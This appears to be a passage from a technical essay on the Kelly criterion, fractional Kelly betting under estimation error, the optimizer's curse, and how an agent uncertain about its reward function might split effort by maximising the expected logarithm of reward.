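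The robot can do better still by switching routes partway through. Taking the direct route gains an average of 9.1 points on the current trip but reduces the robot's expected future earnings by 1 per cent, so it is worthwhile only if those earnings are below 910 points. To maximise its expected total, the robot should take the safe route until 11 trips remain and the direct route from then on. Heavy discounting also favours the direct route. If the robot values each trip at a constant fraction of the one before, it will prefer always taking the safe route only if that fraction is above about 0.92.

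Maximising the expected logarithm of its total would also keep the robot out of the crowd, but for a poor reason. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a robot with no points yet should refuse the direct route even for a single trip with a one-in-a-billion chance of destruction.

Ergodicity does not distinguish the two routes either. Under a weaker definition in the survey, a process is ergodic if its two averages agree in the long run. On the direct route they agree at zero, because every robot is eventually destroyed. A designer could solve the problem with average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximises expected reward per step over an endless run. It gives the direct route a value of zero and the safe route four points a step. Baumann and colleagues point out that this approach fails on Peters's coin, where an agent using it would still stake everything. Their survey uses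 both the coin and the robot as examples of non-ergodic rewards, but a longer horizon solves the problem only for the robot.

They also consider a robot that might work in either a small town or a big city, with different risks of destruction. They warn that maximising the average over the two places may produce a policy that is best in neither. Suppose the robot must choose one route for 100 trips and thinks the two places equally likely. Nobody attacks robots in the town. In the city, the direct route is as dangerous as before, but a side street takes 14 steps and has a 0.2 per cent risk.

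| Route | Total in town | Expected total in city | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9,000 | 5,649 | 7,324 |
| Side street | 8,600 | 7,786 | 8,193 |
| Safe | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The side street has the highest average, although it is the best route in neither place, so it is a sensible hedge for a robot that can't tell where it is. The robot would make the same choice if it took the logarithm of each expected total before averaging. It knows what a delivery is worth in both places and is uncertain only about the danger. If it could find out where it was before choosing, it would take the direct route in town and the safe route in the city and average 8,500 points, so the information is worth about 307 points.

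## A bettor whose probabilities may be wrong

The gamblers in the coin games so far could know the true odds. Real bettors have to estimate them, and many who use the Kelly criterion stake only a fixed share of the amount it gives, such as half. This is called fractional Kelly. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) note in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that people usually defend it by saying that full Kelly is too volatile for them or that the probability behind it may be wrong. The first reason is about the bettor's preferences and the second is about the bettor's beliefs. An agent that is unsure of its objective could be cautious for either reason.

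### Half the stake for three quarters of the growth

On the 60/40 coin, half Kelly means staking 10 per cent of wealth instead of 20. It keeps about 75 per cent of the growth rate and halves the volatility (the standard deviation of each round's change in log wealth). The table shows the growth rate at each stake if the bettor has misjudged the coin.

| True chance of heads | Staking 20% | Staking 10% | Best possible |
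|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.0% | −0.5% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 65% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 4.6% |

If a bettor at even odds places the full Kelly bet for a 60 per cent chance of winning, but the true chance is 55 per cent, they stake twice the right amount and their long-run growth rate is about zero. In this case, half that bet would be exactly right.

Thorp used conservative estimates when he tested a sports-betting system in 1994, because he thought overbetting was much worse than underbetting. For growth, this is true only of large errors. Someone who bets far too little still can't do worse than zero growth, but someone who stakes half their wealth on a true 60/40 coin loses about 3.4 per cent a round. Near the Kelly stake, overbetting and underbetting by the same amount reduce growth about equally. On the same coin, staking 10 per cent gives growth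 of 1.50 per cent a round and staking 30 per cent gives 1.47 per cent, although with three times the volatility.

Thorp also observed that cautious gamblers find the losses along the way uncomfortable even when their estimates are right. He gives an approximate formula for the chance that a bettor's wealth ever falls to a fraction x of its present level:

x^(2m/s²)

Here m is the mean change in log wealth per round and s² is its variance. At full Kelly the exponent is about 1, so the bettor has a 50 per cent chance of falling to half their money at some point, and a 10 per cent chance of falling to a tenth. If the bettor stakes a share c of the Kelly amount, the exponent is about 2/c − 1. At half Kelly it is 3, and the chance of ever falling to half drops to one in eight. A bettor who wants to keep that chance below one in ten should bet less than about 46 per cent of the Kelly stake.

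Ziemba and MacLean simulated an investor who starts with 1,000 and divides it between American shares and government bills for 40 years. At roughly half Kelly, 4 of the 3,000 runs ended at or below 1,000, the worst with 701. At slightly over full Kelly, which meant borrowing to buy more shares, 221 runs ended at or below 1,000, and the worst ended more than 133,000 in debt. But 28 per cent of all runs at this higher level finished above 100,000, compared with 4 per cent at half Kelly. In his lectures, Ziemba advises betting less when in doubt.

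Ziemba and MacLean also describe fund manager Mohnish Pabrai's investment in Stewart Enterprises. It had an 80 per cent chance of at least doubling over two years, a 19 per cent chance of breaking even and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5 per cent of wealth, and Pabrai invested 10 per cent. They think a much smaller bet than the Kelly stake was appropriate, partly because Pabrai had other opportunities and might have miscalculated the probabilities.

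People who bet this way have impressive records. Thorp's sports bettors turned $50,000 into $173,000 in 101 days of betting, and his two hedge funds went nearly 30 years without a losing year. Ziemba estimates that John Maynard Keynes, who managed the endowment of King's College, Cambridge, bet about 80 per cent of the Kelly fraction. But these records are weak evidence about the best fraction, because no staking rule makes money without favourable bets, and finding those was harder than deciding how much to stake.

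### Baker and McHale's shrinkage factor

Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, ask how far a bettor should cut the Kelly stake to allow for estimation error. In their model, an event has a true probability p, but the bettor has only an estimate q. The possible values of q have mean p and standard deviation σ. The bettor calculates the Kelly stake from q and multiplies it by a shrinkage factor k. The best k maximizes expected growth, averaged over the possible values of q.

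For an even-money bet, a short approximation gives the answer. Write m = 2p − 1 for the correct Kelly stake. If the bettor stakes x, the expected logarithm is about mx − x²/2. The uncorrected stake, 2q − 1, has mean m and variance 4σ², so its average square is m² + 4σ². Expected growth is therefore about

km² − k²(m² + 4σ²)/2

and this is highest when

k = m²/(m² + 4σ²)

The LessWrong post *Never Go Full Kelly* gives the same rule in the form 1 − 1/(1 + S²), where S is the bettor's edge divided by its standard deviation (m/2σ here).

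On the 60/40 coin, k is 0.8 if σ is 5 percentage points and 0.5 if σ is 10 points. A bettor who estimated the chance of heads from 24 trial tosses would have a σ of 10 points, and would need 96 tosses to reduce it to 5. Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, plotted the exact best factor for a true chance of 70 per cent. It was about a half when σ was 20 points and close to 1 when σ was 5 points. The approximation gives 0.5 and 0.94 for these two cases.

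Baker and McHale prove that full Kelly is never best in this model, provided the bettor can back either side. Because k depends on p, which the bettor doesn't know, they compared several ways of estimating k. Their shrunken bets outperformed ordinary Kelly bets in a simulation and on tennis betting data. *Kelly Betting on Horse Races with Uncertainty in Probability Estimates* also reports that allowing for estimation error improved returns on simulated data.

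Share portfolios lead to the same formula. Rising and Wyner (2012), in *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators*, show that holding a fraction of the Kelly portfolio is approximately the same as moving the estimated returns towards the return on cash and then holding the full Kelly portfolio for those returns. For a single asset, the fraction that makes the adjusted estimate most accurate is the square of the excess return divided by the sum of that square and the original estimate's variance. Ziemba and MacLean give American shares an excess return of 6.3 per cent a year and a standard deviation of 20.3 per cent. With those figures, the best fraction would be about 0.49 with ten years of data and about 0.88 with 76 years.

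Rising and Wyner conclude that fractional Kelly succeeds in practice because it reduces estimation error rather than risk. Their simulation supports part of this. Across 1,000 portfolios of 25 shares, correcting the estimated average returns saved far more growth than knowing the true variances and correlations. But the simulation measures only growth, so it can't show how much investors value steadier returns.

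### Why a Bayesian bettor needs only the mean

These results might suggest that uncertainty about a probability is itself a reason to bet less. For a bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, it isn't. Suppose the bettor thinks a coin equally likely to have a 55 or a 65 per cent chance of heads. Staking 20 per cent gives growth of about zero on the first coin and 4.0 per cent on the second, which averages 2.0 per cent, exactly as on a certain 60/40 coin. The same is true of any stake f, because the expected logarithm is linear in the probability:

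E[p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)] = p̄ log(1 + f) + (1 − p̄) log(1 − f)

where E averages over the bettor's uncertainty about p, and p̄ is the mean of that distribution. Only the mean affects the best stake, so the bettor should still stake 20 per cent. Ignorance does cost them something. If they could find out which coin they had, they would stake 10 or 30 per cent accordingly and average 2.5 per cent a round.

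Baker and McHale's result is consistent with this because they hold the truth fixed and average over the bettor's possible estimates, while a Bayesian holds the evidence fixed and averages over what the truth might be. For example, suppose every toss has a 60 per cent chance of heads, but the bettor's estimate is 50 per cent half the time and 70 per cent the other half. Full Kelly stakes nothing on half the tosses and 40 per cent on the rest, so average growth is slightly negative. The best shrinkage factor is exactly a half, which cuts the 40 per cent stake to 20 per cent and gives average growth of 1.0 per cent.

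But events happen 60 per cent of the time whether this bettor assigns them a probability of 70 per cent or 50 per cent. Someone who knew this would replace both figures with 60 per cent and stake 20 per cent of their bankroll on every toss, and the bankroll would grow by 2.0 per cent a round. Shrinkage does better than using the raw estimate, but correcting the probability does better still. The correction can also call for a larger stake, as it does here whenever the raw estimate is 50 per cent.

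In the comments on *Never Go Full Kelly*, Demski used an imagined dialogue to argue that a Bayesian with logarithmic utility and a best estimate of p should bet full Kelly on p. If events they call 70 per cent likely happen 60 per cent of the time, they should correct their probabilities. The post's author replied that even a calibrated bettor, whose 70 per cent events do happen 70 per cent of the time, should bet less if they are uncertain. Demski is right about a bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. In Baker and McHale's model, estimates scatter around the true probability and the highest ones tend to be too high, so a bettor who takes them at face value is generally not calibrated.

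A Bayesian bettor makes the correction by starting from a prior, a distribution over p that describes their beliefs before they see the evidence. Suppose experience with similar coins counts as much as 20 tosses, ten of them heads, and the bettor then sees 14 heads in 20 tosses of this one. The raw estimate is 70 per cent, but the mean of their updated distribution is 24/40, or 60 per cent. They stake 20 per cent of their wealth, half the raw Kelly bet. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the mean is 80/120 and they stake a third of their wealth, five sixths of the raw Kelly bet. Browne and Whitt (1996), in *Portfolio Choice and the Bayesian Kelly Criterion*, derive the best policy for a bettor who learns this way and calculate what the learning costs.

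### Averaging with the market

The odds on offer are another source of evidence. If the market's probability for an event is r, the Kelly stake for someone who believes p is (p − r)/(1 − r). Beygelzimer and colleagues replace p with a weighted average of the two probabilities, λp + (1 − λ)r, and the stake becomes

(λp + (1 − λ)r − r)/(1 − r) = λ(p − r)/(1 − r)

Betting a fraction of the Kelly stake for one's own probability is therefore the same as betting the full Kelly stake for an average of that probability and the market's. In the coin example, the bettor puts the chance of winning at 60 per cent, and even-money odds imply 50 per cent. The average is 55 per cent, for which the full Kelly stake is 10 per cent of the bankroll, the same as half the Kelly stake for 60 per cent.

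The weights have a Bayesian interpretation. If the bettor has seen t independent trials and thinks the market has seen t′, λ should be t/(t + t′), so half Kelly suits someone who thinks they know as much as the market, from different evidence. Most people probably know less than the market. In ProbabilitySports, an online prediction contest, the plain average of all the forecasts beat 99.7 per cent of participants.

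Before the 2020 American presidential election, betting markets gave Joe Biden about a 60 per cent chance, while the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave him about 90 per cent. Under the Kelly criterion, someone who fully trusted the site should have bet 75 per cent of their wealth on Biden. *Never Go Full Kelly* quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that if the site gave 90 per cent and the markets 62 per cent in 2024, he would settle on roughly 80. The Kelly bet at 80 per cent is just under two thirds of the Kelly bet at 90.

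Averaging can also go wrong. In the post's example, a detective thinks a suspect is 40 per cent likely to be guilty because of a bloody sock, and a colleague thinks 20 per cent because of an overheard conversation. If both clues point to guilt, together they could justify a figure above 40 per cent. In Haghani and Dewey's experiment, there was no reason to average, because the instructions gave the coin's true chance of heads and the even-money odds added no information about it. A player who bet half Kelly there could justify it only by a dislike of risk.

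Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest learning λ from results. In effect, the bettor puts half their money into an account that bets full Kelly on their own probabilities, keeps the other half in cash and never moves money between the two. If their probabilities are good, the betting account grows to hold most of their wealth and λ rises towards 1. Even if their probabilities are bad, they lose at most half their starting wealth. A bettor who always bets half Kelly gives the market's probabilities the same weight as their own, even after beating the market for a thousand rounds.

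### Proebsting's paradox

The computer scientist Todd Proebsting found a case in which improving odds lead a Kelly bettor to stake more than seems sensible. He emailed it to Thorp, who published it in 2008. A bettor thinks an event has a 50 per cent chance. Someone offers odds of 2 to 1, so a winning dollar earns two dollars of profit, and the bettor stakes 25 per cent of their wealth. The offer then improves to 5 to 1. To maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, the bettor should add 22.5 per cent, for a total of 47.5 per cent. Yet if the offer had been 5 to 1 from the start, they would have staked only 40 per cent.

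Zambrano (2014), in *Subtle price discrimination and surplus extraction under uncertainty*, explains that the better offer makes the first bet look expensive. At the new odds, holding that bet is equivalent to having lost 12.5 per cent of the bettor's wealth. The bettor therefore ends up with 12.5 per cent less than if they had waited, with 0.525 times their starting wealth instead of 0.6 if they lose, and 2.625 times instead of 3 if they win. The total stake is larger because it includes money already committed at the worse odds.

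Thorp extended the sequence to 2 to 1, 4 to 1, 8 to 1 and so on. The bettor stakes a quarter of their remaining cash on each offer, so after ten offers they have staked about 94 per cent of their wealth on one event, with an even chance of losing it. Each bet still raises the expected logarithm of their wealth, but they mistakenly treat every offer as the last. A bettor who thought there was an even chance of a 5 to 1 offer following the 2 to 1 offer would stake nothing on the first and wait.

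Half Kelly doesn't remove the problem. Zambrano's half-Kelly bettor stakes 12.5 per cent at 2 to 1 and another 12.5 per cent at 5 to 1, but would stake only 20 per cent in total if the better odds came first. A bookmaker could still induce the bettor to risk almost everything by offering a suitable series of odds, because even as the probability implied by the odds approaches zero, its average with the bettor's own 50 per cent never falls below 25 per cent.

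Zambrano's solution is to make the bettor suspicious more quickly. If they take the geometric mean of their own probability and the probability implied by the odds, their belief falls towards zero as the offers improve. With equal weights, they never risk more than about 19.2 per cent of their wealth on the event, whatever the schedule. Zambrano does not defend this particular rule, but it protects the bettor by changing their beliefs, leaving their utility logarithmic.

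### Overestimated objectives

An agent that maximises expected reward can make a similar error when it picks the policy with the highest estimated reward. Suppose three policies are all worth zero, and the agent's estimates are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so the agent should expect to be disappointed by that amount. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer’s curse* quotes this example from their paper. With 30 options, the disappointment is about twice the standard deviation, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. It is smaller when some options really are much better than others. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results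 without changing this finding.

The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what the agent would have expected beforehand, and then choose the highest. Suppose policies of a certain kind are worth 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The agent estimates a familiar policy at 6, with a standard error of 1, and a novel one at 8, with a standard error of 3. If the policies' values and the estimation errors are normally distributed, the weight on each estimate is 2² divided by the sum of 2² and the squared standard error. That is 0.8 for the familiar policy and about 0.31 for the novel one, so the corrected estimates are 5.6 and about 5.2. The agent now prefers the familiar policy, although it is still maximising expected reward. If both estimates were equally reliable, shrinking them would lower both but leave their ranking unchanged.

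The accuracy of the correction depends on the prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, discusses two papers that use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the estimates for all the options together help determine how far to shrink each one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian results are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after someone has selected the best-looking result. An agent with several reward hypotheses may also be unable to check its calibration. A bettor sees who won, but the agent may never observe the true reward, particularly if its designer misspecified the one it was given.

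### When caution stands in for better credences

In the earlier choice, policy A earns 10 under the first reward hypothesis (credence 0.6) and 1 under the second, while policy B earns 5 under both. B has the higher expected logarithm, but an agent that maximises expected reward would also choose B if its credence in the first hypothesis were below 4/9, or if it corrected the 10 to anything below about 7.7. A designer who thinks B is obviously better may therefore be doubting the numbers, and in that case should change them.

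The two kinds of caution lead to different bets once the doubts are removed. Suppose two half-Kelly bettors receive proof that the coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads. The one who distrusted their estimate will double their stake to 20 per cent. The other, if they share the tastes of Samuelson's cautious investor Harriet, will keep betting about 10 per cent. Likewise, an agent that chose B only because it distrusted its credences and the figure of 10 would switch to A if it had excellent evidence for those numbers. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm would still choose B, and would need a reason other than estimation error for doing so.

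The logarithm is also a crude way to correct estimates. It applies the same penalty to a policy whose reward varies between hypotheses, regardless of how many demonstrations the estimates came from or how many policies the agent compared. If B's two fives were wild guesses and A's figures were reliable, the logarithm would still favour B. But it may be a useful rule of thumb for a designer who knows that high estimates tend to be wrong but can't say by how much. A half-Kelly bettor makes a similar compromise, giving up a quarter of the growth if their probability is right in exchange for some protection if it is too high.

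## One budget and two rival reward functions

Suppose an agent has excellent evidence for its credences and for the rewards of its options, so its estimates need no correction. It has one unit of budget to divide between two projects. Project A earns 1 per unit spent if reward hypothesis 1 is true, and nothing otherwise. Project B earns v per unit spent if hypothesis 2 is true, and nothing otherwise. The agent has credence 0.6 in hypothesis 1 and 0.4 in hypothesis 2, and must spend the budget before learning which is true.

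### The two allocations

If the agent spends x on A and the rest on B, it earns x under hypothesis 1 and v(1 − x) under hypothesis 2. Its expected reward is

0.6x + 0.4v(1 − x) = 0.4v + (0.6 − 0.4v)x

This is a straight line in x, so its highest point is at one end. The agent should spend everything on A if v is below 1.5 and everything on B if v is above 1.5. If v is exactly 1.5, every split is equally good.

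The expected logarithm of reward is

0.6 log x + 0.4 log(v(1 − x)) = 0.6 log x + 0.4 log(1 − x) + 0.4 log v

Here v appears only in the last term, which the agent can't affect. The slope, 0.6/x − 0.4/(1 − x), is zero at x = 0.6, so the agent spends 60 per cent on A whatever v is. Kelly's gambler at the racetrack likewise divides his money in proportion to his probabilities and ignores the odds.

Two effects of v cancel out. A higher v makes each unit spent on B more productive, which is a reason to spend more on B. It also makes the agent better off under hypothesis 2 however it divides the budget, which is a reason to spend more on A. An agent that cared only about its worse outcome would respond only to the second effect and spend v/(1 + v) of the budget on A, which is half when v is 1 and about 91 per cent when v is 10.

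The table shows how much expected reward the agent gives up by splitting the budget 60/40, which earns 0.36 + 0.16v on average.

| v | Best expected reward | Expected reward of the 60/40 split | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 (all on A) | 0.38 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.60 (all on A) | 0.52 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 0.60 (any division) | 0.60 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.0 (all on B) | 1.96 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 400 (all on B) | 160 | 60% |

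When v is 1, the agent gives up 0.08 in expected reward to avoid a 40 per cent chance of earning nothing, and it is sure of earning at least 0.4. This seems a reasonable trade. When v is 10, it gives up 2.04 to avoid earning nothing under hypothesis 1, where the most it could have earned is 1.

### Rewards without a common scale

The last comparison assumes that a unit of reward means the same thing under both hypotheses. Suppose hypothesis 1 counts clean rooms and hypothesis 2 counts cooked meals. To maximise expected reward, a household robot needs to know how many clean rooms a meal is worth, as well as how many rooms it can clean or meals it can cook in an hour. Counting half-meals instead of meals would double v and could move the whole budget from A to B, but it would not change the allocation that maximises the expected logarithm.

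Bounding every reward function is one way to give them a common scale. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the designer's true reward function as a random variable and assumes that it assigns every outcome a value between −1 and 1. These bounds rule out enormous stakes, but they do not determine v. If the best available outcome scores 1 under both hypotheses, v is 1 and the agent should choose A. If it scores only 0.5 under hypothesis 1 because that hypothesis ranks some unavailable outcome higher, v is 2 in units of A's reward and the agent should choose B.

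With only projects A and B available, taking the logarithm makes an improvement in B indistinguishable from a change of units. Adding a third project makes it possible to distinguish the two. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider three options evaluated by two moral theories. The first is worth 1 under one theory and 0 under the other, the second has these values reversed, and the third, a compromise, is worth 0.7 under both. For credences between 0.3 and 0.7, the compromise has the highest expected logarithm. With our agent's credences, it also has the highest expected reward, at 0.7 against 0.6 for A.

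If hypothesis 2 uses a unit a tenth of the size, B earns 10 and the compromise earns 7 under it. The agent that maximises the expected logarithm keeps the compromise, while the agent that maximises expected reward switches to B, which averages 4.0 against the compromise's 3.22. But if B really becomes ten times as productive and the compromise still earns 0.7 under both hypotheses, the first agent also abandons the compromise and goes back to splitting its budget 60/40 between A and B. This agent can respond to real differences in productivity if the available options reveal them.

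Economists studying fair division have found a similar result for groups of people. Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* describes people who share a room with one radio, each of whom likes only one station. If three of five people like jazz and two like news, maximising the product of their utilities means playing jazz 60 per cent of the time. It makes no difference how intensely anyone enjoys their station, because multiplying one person's utility by a constant doesn't change which division maximises the product. Maximising the sum could give all the time to the two news listeners if they were enthusiastic enough, so people would have a reason to exaggerate their enthusiasm.

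The analogy is imperfect because both groups in the room exist and both hear something they like. If hypothesis 1 is true, the 40 per cent of the budget that the agent spent on B benefits nobody. So an argument from fairness to the listeners doesn't carry over to reward hypotheses unless there is some reason to treat a hypothesis like a person with a claim. Moulin also gives a case where proportional shares are wrong even for people. If several boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, he thinks almost anyone would go to the boat with the most people rather than draw lots.

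The logarithm does compare rewards across hypotheses in one sense. Near any division of the budget, a 1 per cent increase in reward under hypothesis 1 counts for 1.5 times as much as a 1 per cent increase under hypothesis 2, because the credences are in that ratio. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that three ways of combining people's utilities (adding them, adding them after putting them on a standard range, and multiplying them) each correspond to adding utilities in a common unit, and differ only in the choice of unit. An agent that uses the logarithm therefore doesn't need to be given an exchange rate between rooms and meals, but only because the logarithm sets one.

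### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

The 60/40 rule is most attractive when the credences are very unequal. Suppose the agent has credence 0.999 in hypothesis 1 and 0.001 in hypothesis 2. If it maximises expected reward, it spends everything on B whenever v exceeds 999. If v is a million, this gives an expected reward of 1,000, although the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it will achieve nothing. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its reward spends a thousandth of its budget on B, however large v is.

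Philosophers call the first kind of behaviour fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example is Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human being. If an insect's suffering would count as much as a person's, a credence of one in a billion is enough to make insects the larger concern in expectation. Heiyau therefore devotes nearly all her time and money to a cause she believes is almost certainly worthless. Under the logarithmic rule, someone with a credence of one in a million and $1,000 to give would spend a tenth of a cent on insects.

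The protection gives up a lot of reward if the large stakes are real. With credence 0.001 and v equal to a million, the logarithmic split has an expected reward of about 2, which is 99.8 per cent less than the most the agent could expect. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not think it obvious that a good rule should avoid fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any rule which avoids it will be too timid, because it will reject a slightly smaller chance of success in return for an arbitrarily large increase in the prize. Our agent is timid in this way, since it moves none of its budget from A to B when v rises from a million to a trillion.

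It also gives too much weight to trivial hypotheses. If v is 0.001 and the credences are again 0.6 and 0.4, the agent spends 40 per cent of its budget to earn 0.0004 if hypothesis 2 is true. Few designers would want this if v reflects a real comparison of value. Ignoring v is much easier to justify when nobody knows how to compare the two rewards than when somebody has compared them and found one to be tiny.

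A hypothesis with a tiny credence can still determine the decision if the agent can't divide its budget. Suppose it must choose A, B or a project C that earns a millionth of a unit under either hypothesis. A earns nothing under hypothesis 2 and B earns nothing under hypothesis 1, so both have a geometric mean of zero. The agent chooses C, even if it has credence 0.999999 in hypothesis 1 and A would earn a whole unit under that hypothesis. An agent that maximises expected reward would choose A unless B's reward under hypothesis 2 were enormous. The logarithm makes the agent sensitive to unlikely zeros instead of unlikely jackpots. This is harmless in the original problem only because the agent can avoid a zero by giving B a small share of its budget.

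### Where each hypothesis puts its zero

Suppose the agent has already finished a task that is worth 1 if hypothesis 1 is true and nothing if hypothesis 2 is. It now earns 1 + x or v(1 − x). The expected reward of every division rises by 0.6, so the agent that maximises it makes the same choice as before. The other agent maximises

0.6 log(1 + x) + 0.4 log(1 − x) + 0.4 log v

Apart from the last term, this is the formula for the 60/40 coin, and its maximum is at x = 0.2. Including the finished task in the reward therefore cuts A's share of the budget from 60 to 20 per cent, even though A and B are unchanged. A bettor's money outside the game affects the Kelly stake for the same reason.

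The general formula makes the dependence explicit. Let b₁ and b₂ be the baseline rewards under the two hypotheses, each measured as a multiple of what the whole budget could add. If p₁ and p₂ are the credences, the share of the budget that goes to A is

x = p₁(1 + b₂) − p₂b₁

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. A baseline of 1.5 under hypothesis 1 is enough to bring A's share down to zero. A baseline of two thirds under hypothesis 2 brings it up to 100 per cent. By choosing the baselines, a designer can therefore get any division at all. Moulin points out that someone whose utility enters a product always gains by raising their zero. If hypothesis 1 counted only rewards above 0.5, b₁ would be −0.5 and A's share would rise to 80 per cent.

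The two criteria are sensitive to different conventions because one adds rewards and the other multiplies them. Suppose we replace the reward V₂ under hypothesis 2 with cV₂ + d, where c changes its scale and d changes its zero point:

- The expected reward becomes 0.6V₁ + 0.4cV₂ + 0.4d. The last term is the same for every option, so d doesn't matter, but c changes how much V₂ counts against V₁.
- If only the scale changes, the expected logarithm becomes 0.6 log V₁ + 0.4 log V₂ + 0.4 log c, and c doesn't matter. If d is not zero, it stays inside the logarithm with V₂ and changes the ratios between options.

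Any criterion of this kind needs either a common scale or zero points, unless it drops one of four reasonable conditions. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, gives these conditions for ranking outcomes for a group: the ranking should treat everyone alike, approve changes that benefit everyone, ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect, and never object to a transfer that makes two people's utilities more equal without changing their total. Under mild technical assumptions, the sum of utilities is the only such ranking that is unaffected when each person's zero moves separately, and the product is the only one that is unaffected when each person's scale changes separately. We can apply these results to our agent by counting hypothesis 1 as three people and hypothesis 2 as two.

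If the agent earns nothing when it does nothing, the reward has a natural zero, and 60/40 is a sensible reading of the rule. Many reward functions have no natural zero. A reward between −1 and 1, for example, has to be raised by at least 1 before the agent can safely take its logarithm, so a programmer might add 1 just to prevent an error message. If A and B still earn what they did in the original problem with v equal to 1, adding that constant under both hypotheses changes A's share from 60 to 80 per cent.

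Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider measuring each theory's gains from the worst available option, which would remove the finished task from the calculation and restore the 60/40 split. But the result then depends on which options are available. Suppose the agent could also spend its budget on project D, which earns −1 under hypothesis 1 and nothing under hypothesis 2. Nobody would choose D, but adding it lowers the worst reward under hypothesis 1 by 1, so A's share falls to 20 per cent again.

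Expected reward has the same problem if the agent sets its scale from the available options. Without D, dividing each hypothesis's rewards by their range makes v equal to 1, and the agent chooses A. Adding D doubles the range under hypothesis 1. A is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on average and B is worth 0.4, so the agent switches to B. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that, when setting either the zero or the scale, the agent ignore any option that is worse than some other option under at least one theory and no better under any. This rule excludes D, but gaining an attractive new option could still change how the agent ranks the old ones.

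The zero point also determines how well the logarithm protects against fanaticism. The earlier agent with credence 0.001 in hypothesis 2 spends everything on B if b₂ is zero and b₁ is 999 or more. b₁ could easily be that large if the agent counts all the good already in the world under hypothesis 1, since its own budget could add very little to that. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a general condition of this kind and conclude that their version of the rule resists fanaticism better than expected value does but is not immune to it.

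When both baselines are large, the agent usually stops splitting its budget. Suppose the whole budget would add 1 per cent to the baseline under either hypothesis, so b₁ and b₂ are both 100. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the formula gives 20.6 as the fraction to spend on A. Because this is above 1, the agent spends everything on A. The logarithm is nearly a straight line over such small changes, so the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected reward, measured in units of each hypothesis's baseline. An agent with a small budget therefore hedges only if it leaves most of what already exists out of the calculation.

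### An objective that stays the same

Kelly's reason for using the logarithm was long-run growth. To see whether it applies here, suppose v is 1 and the agent receives a new unit of budget every round but never learns which hypothesis is true. After n rounds, an agent that always spends everything on A has earned n under hypothesis 1 and nothing under hypothesis 2. One that always splits its budget has earned 0.6n and 0.4n respectively. The first agent is ahead if hypothesis 1 is true, which has probability 0.6 however many rounds there are.

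Letting the rewards compound doesn't help the case for splitting the budget. Suppose each unit spent on the right project returns two units to spend in the next round. Splitting the budget is then like making the Kelly bet on a coin whose later tosses all match the first, so the growth rate never approaches its expected value. The agent that spends everything on A still has a 0.6 probability of being ahead of the one that splits, now by a factor that grows without limit.

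Breiman's growth theorem assumes independent rounds. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, proved a more general theorem with no restriction on how the returns in different rounds are related. Their investor maximises the expected logarithm of the next return, given what happened in earlier rounds. They showed that no rival's fortune can keep exceeding this investor's by a factor that grows exponentially. As in Breiman's theorem, the ratio of the rival's fortune to this investor's converges to a limit whose expected value is at most 1.

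This theorem does apply to an agent that observes its rewards and reinvests them, but such an agent can still be more likely to be behind a rival than ahead. To maximise the expected logarithm, the agent splits its budget 60/40 in the first round. It then knows which hypothesis is true and spends everything on the right project from then on, so after n rounds it has 0.6 × 2ⁿ or 0.4 × 2ⁿ. A rival that starts with everything on A has 2ⁿ if hypothesis 1 is true, and is broke after the first round if it is not. The rival's fortune is therefore five thirds of the agent's in every round with probability 0.6, and zero otherwise. This ratio has an expected value of exactly 1, as the theorem allows.

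The agent has avoided a 40 per cent chance of ruin, which may be worth a great deal to it, but it could have had the same protection in a single round. On average, the rival ends with 0.60 × 2ⁿ and the agent with 0.52 × 2ⁿ, so the agent also gives up the same proportion of the average return as it would in a single round. Playing more rounds adds nothing to the argument, because the first round removes all the uncertainty about the objective.

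Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, justify maximising the expected logarithm of wealth without relying on the long run. They consider two investors who each want to finish a single round with at least as much as the other. Before investing, each may swap their one unit of capital for a random non-negative amount that averages at most one unit. The best strategy is to swap it for an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, then invest that amount to maximise the expected logarithm.

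With v equal to 1, an agent that follows this strategy will match or beat a rival that spends one unit on A exactly half the time. If hypothesis 2 is true, the rival earns nothing and the agent is always ahead. If hypothesis 1 is true, the agent earns 60 per cent of its random budget. This exceeds 1 only when the budget is above 5/3, which has probability 1/6. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. Without the random budget, the agent would be ahead only 40 per cent of the time.

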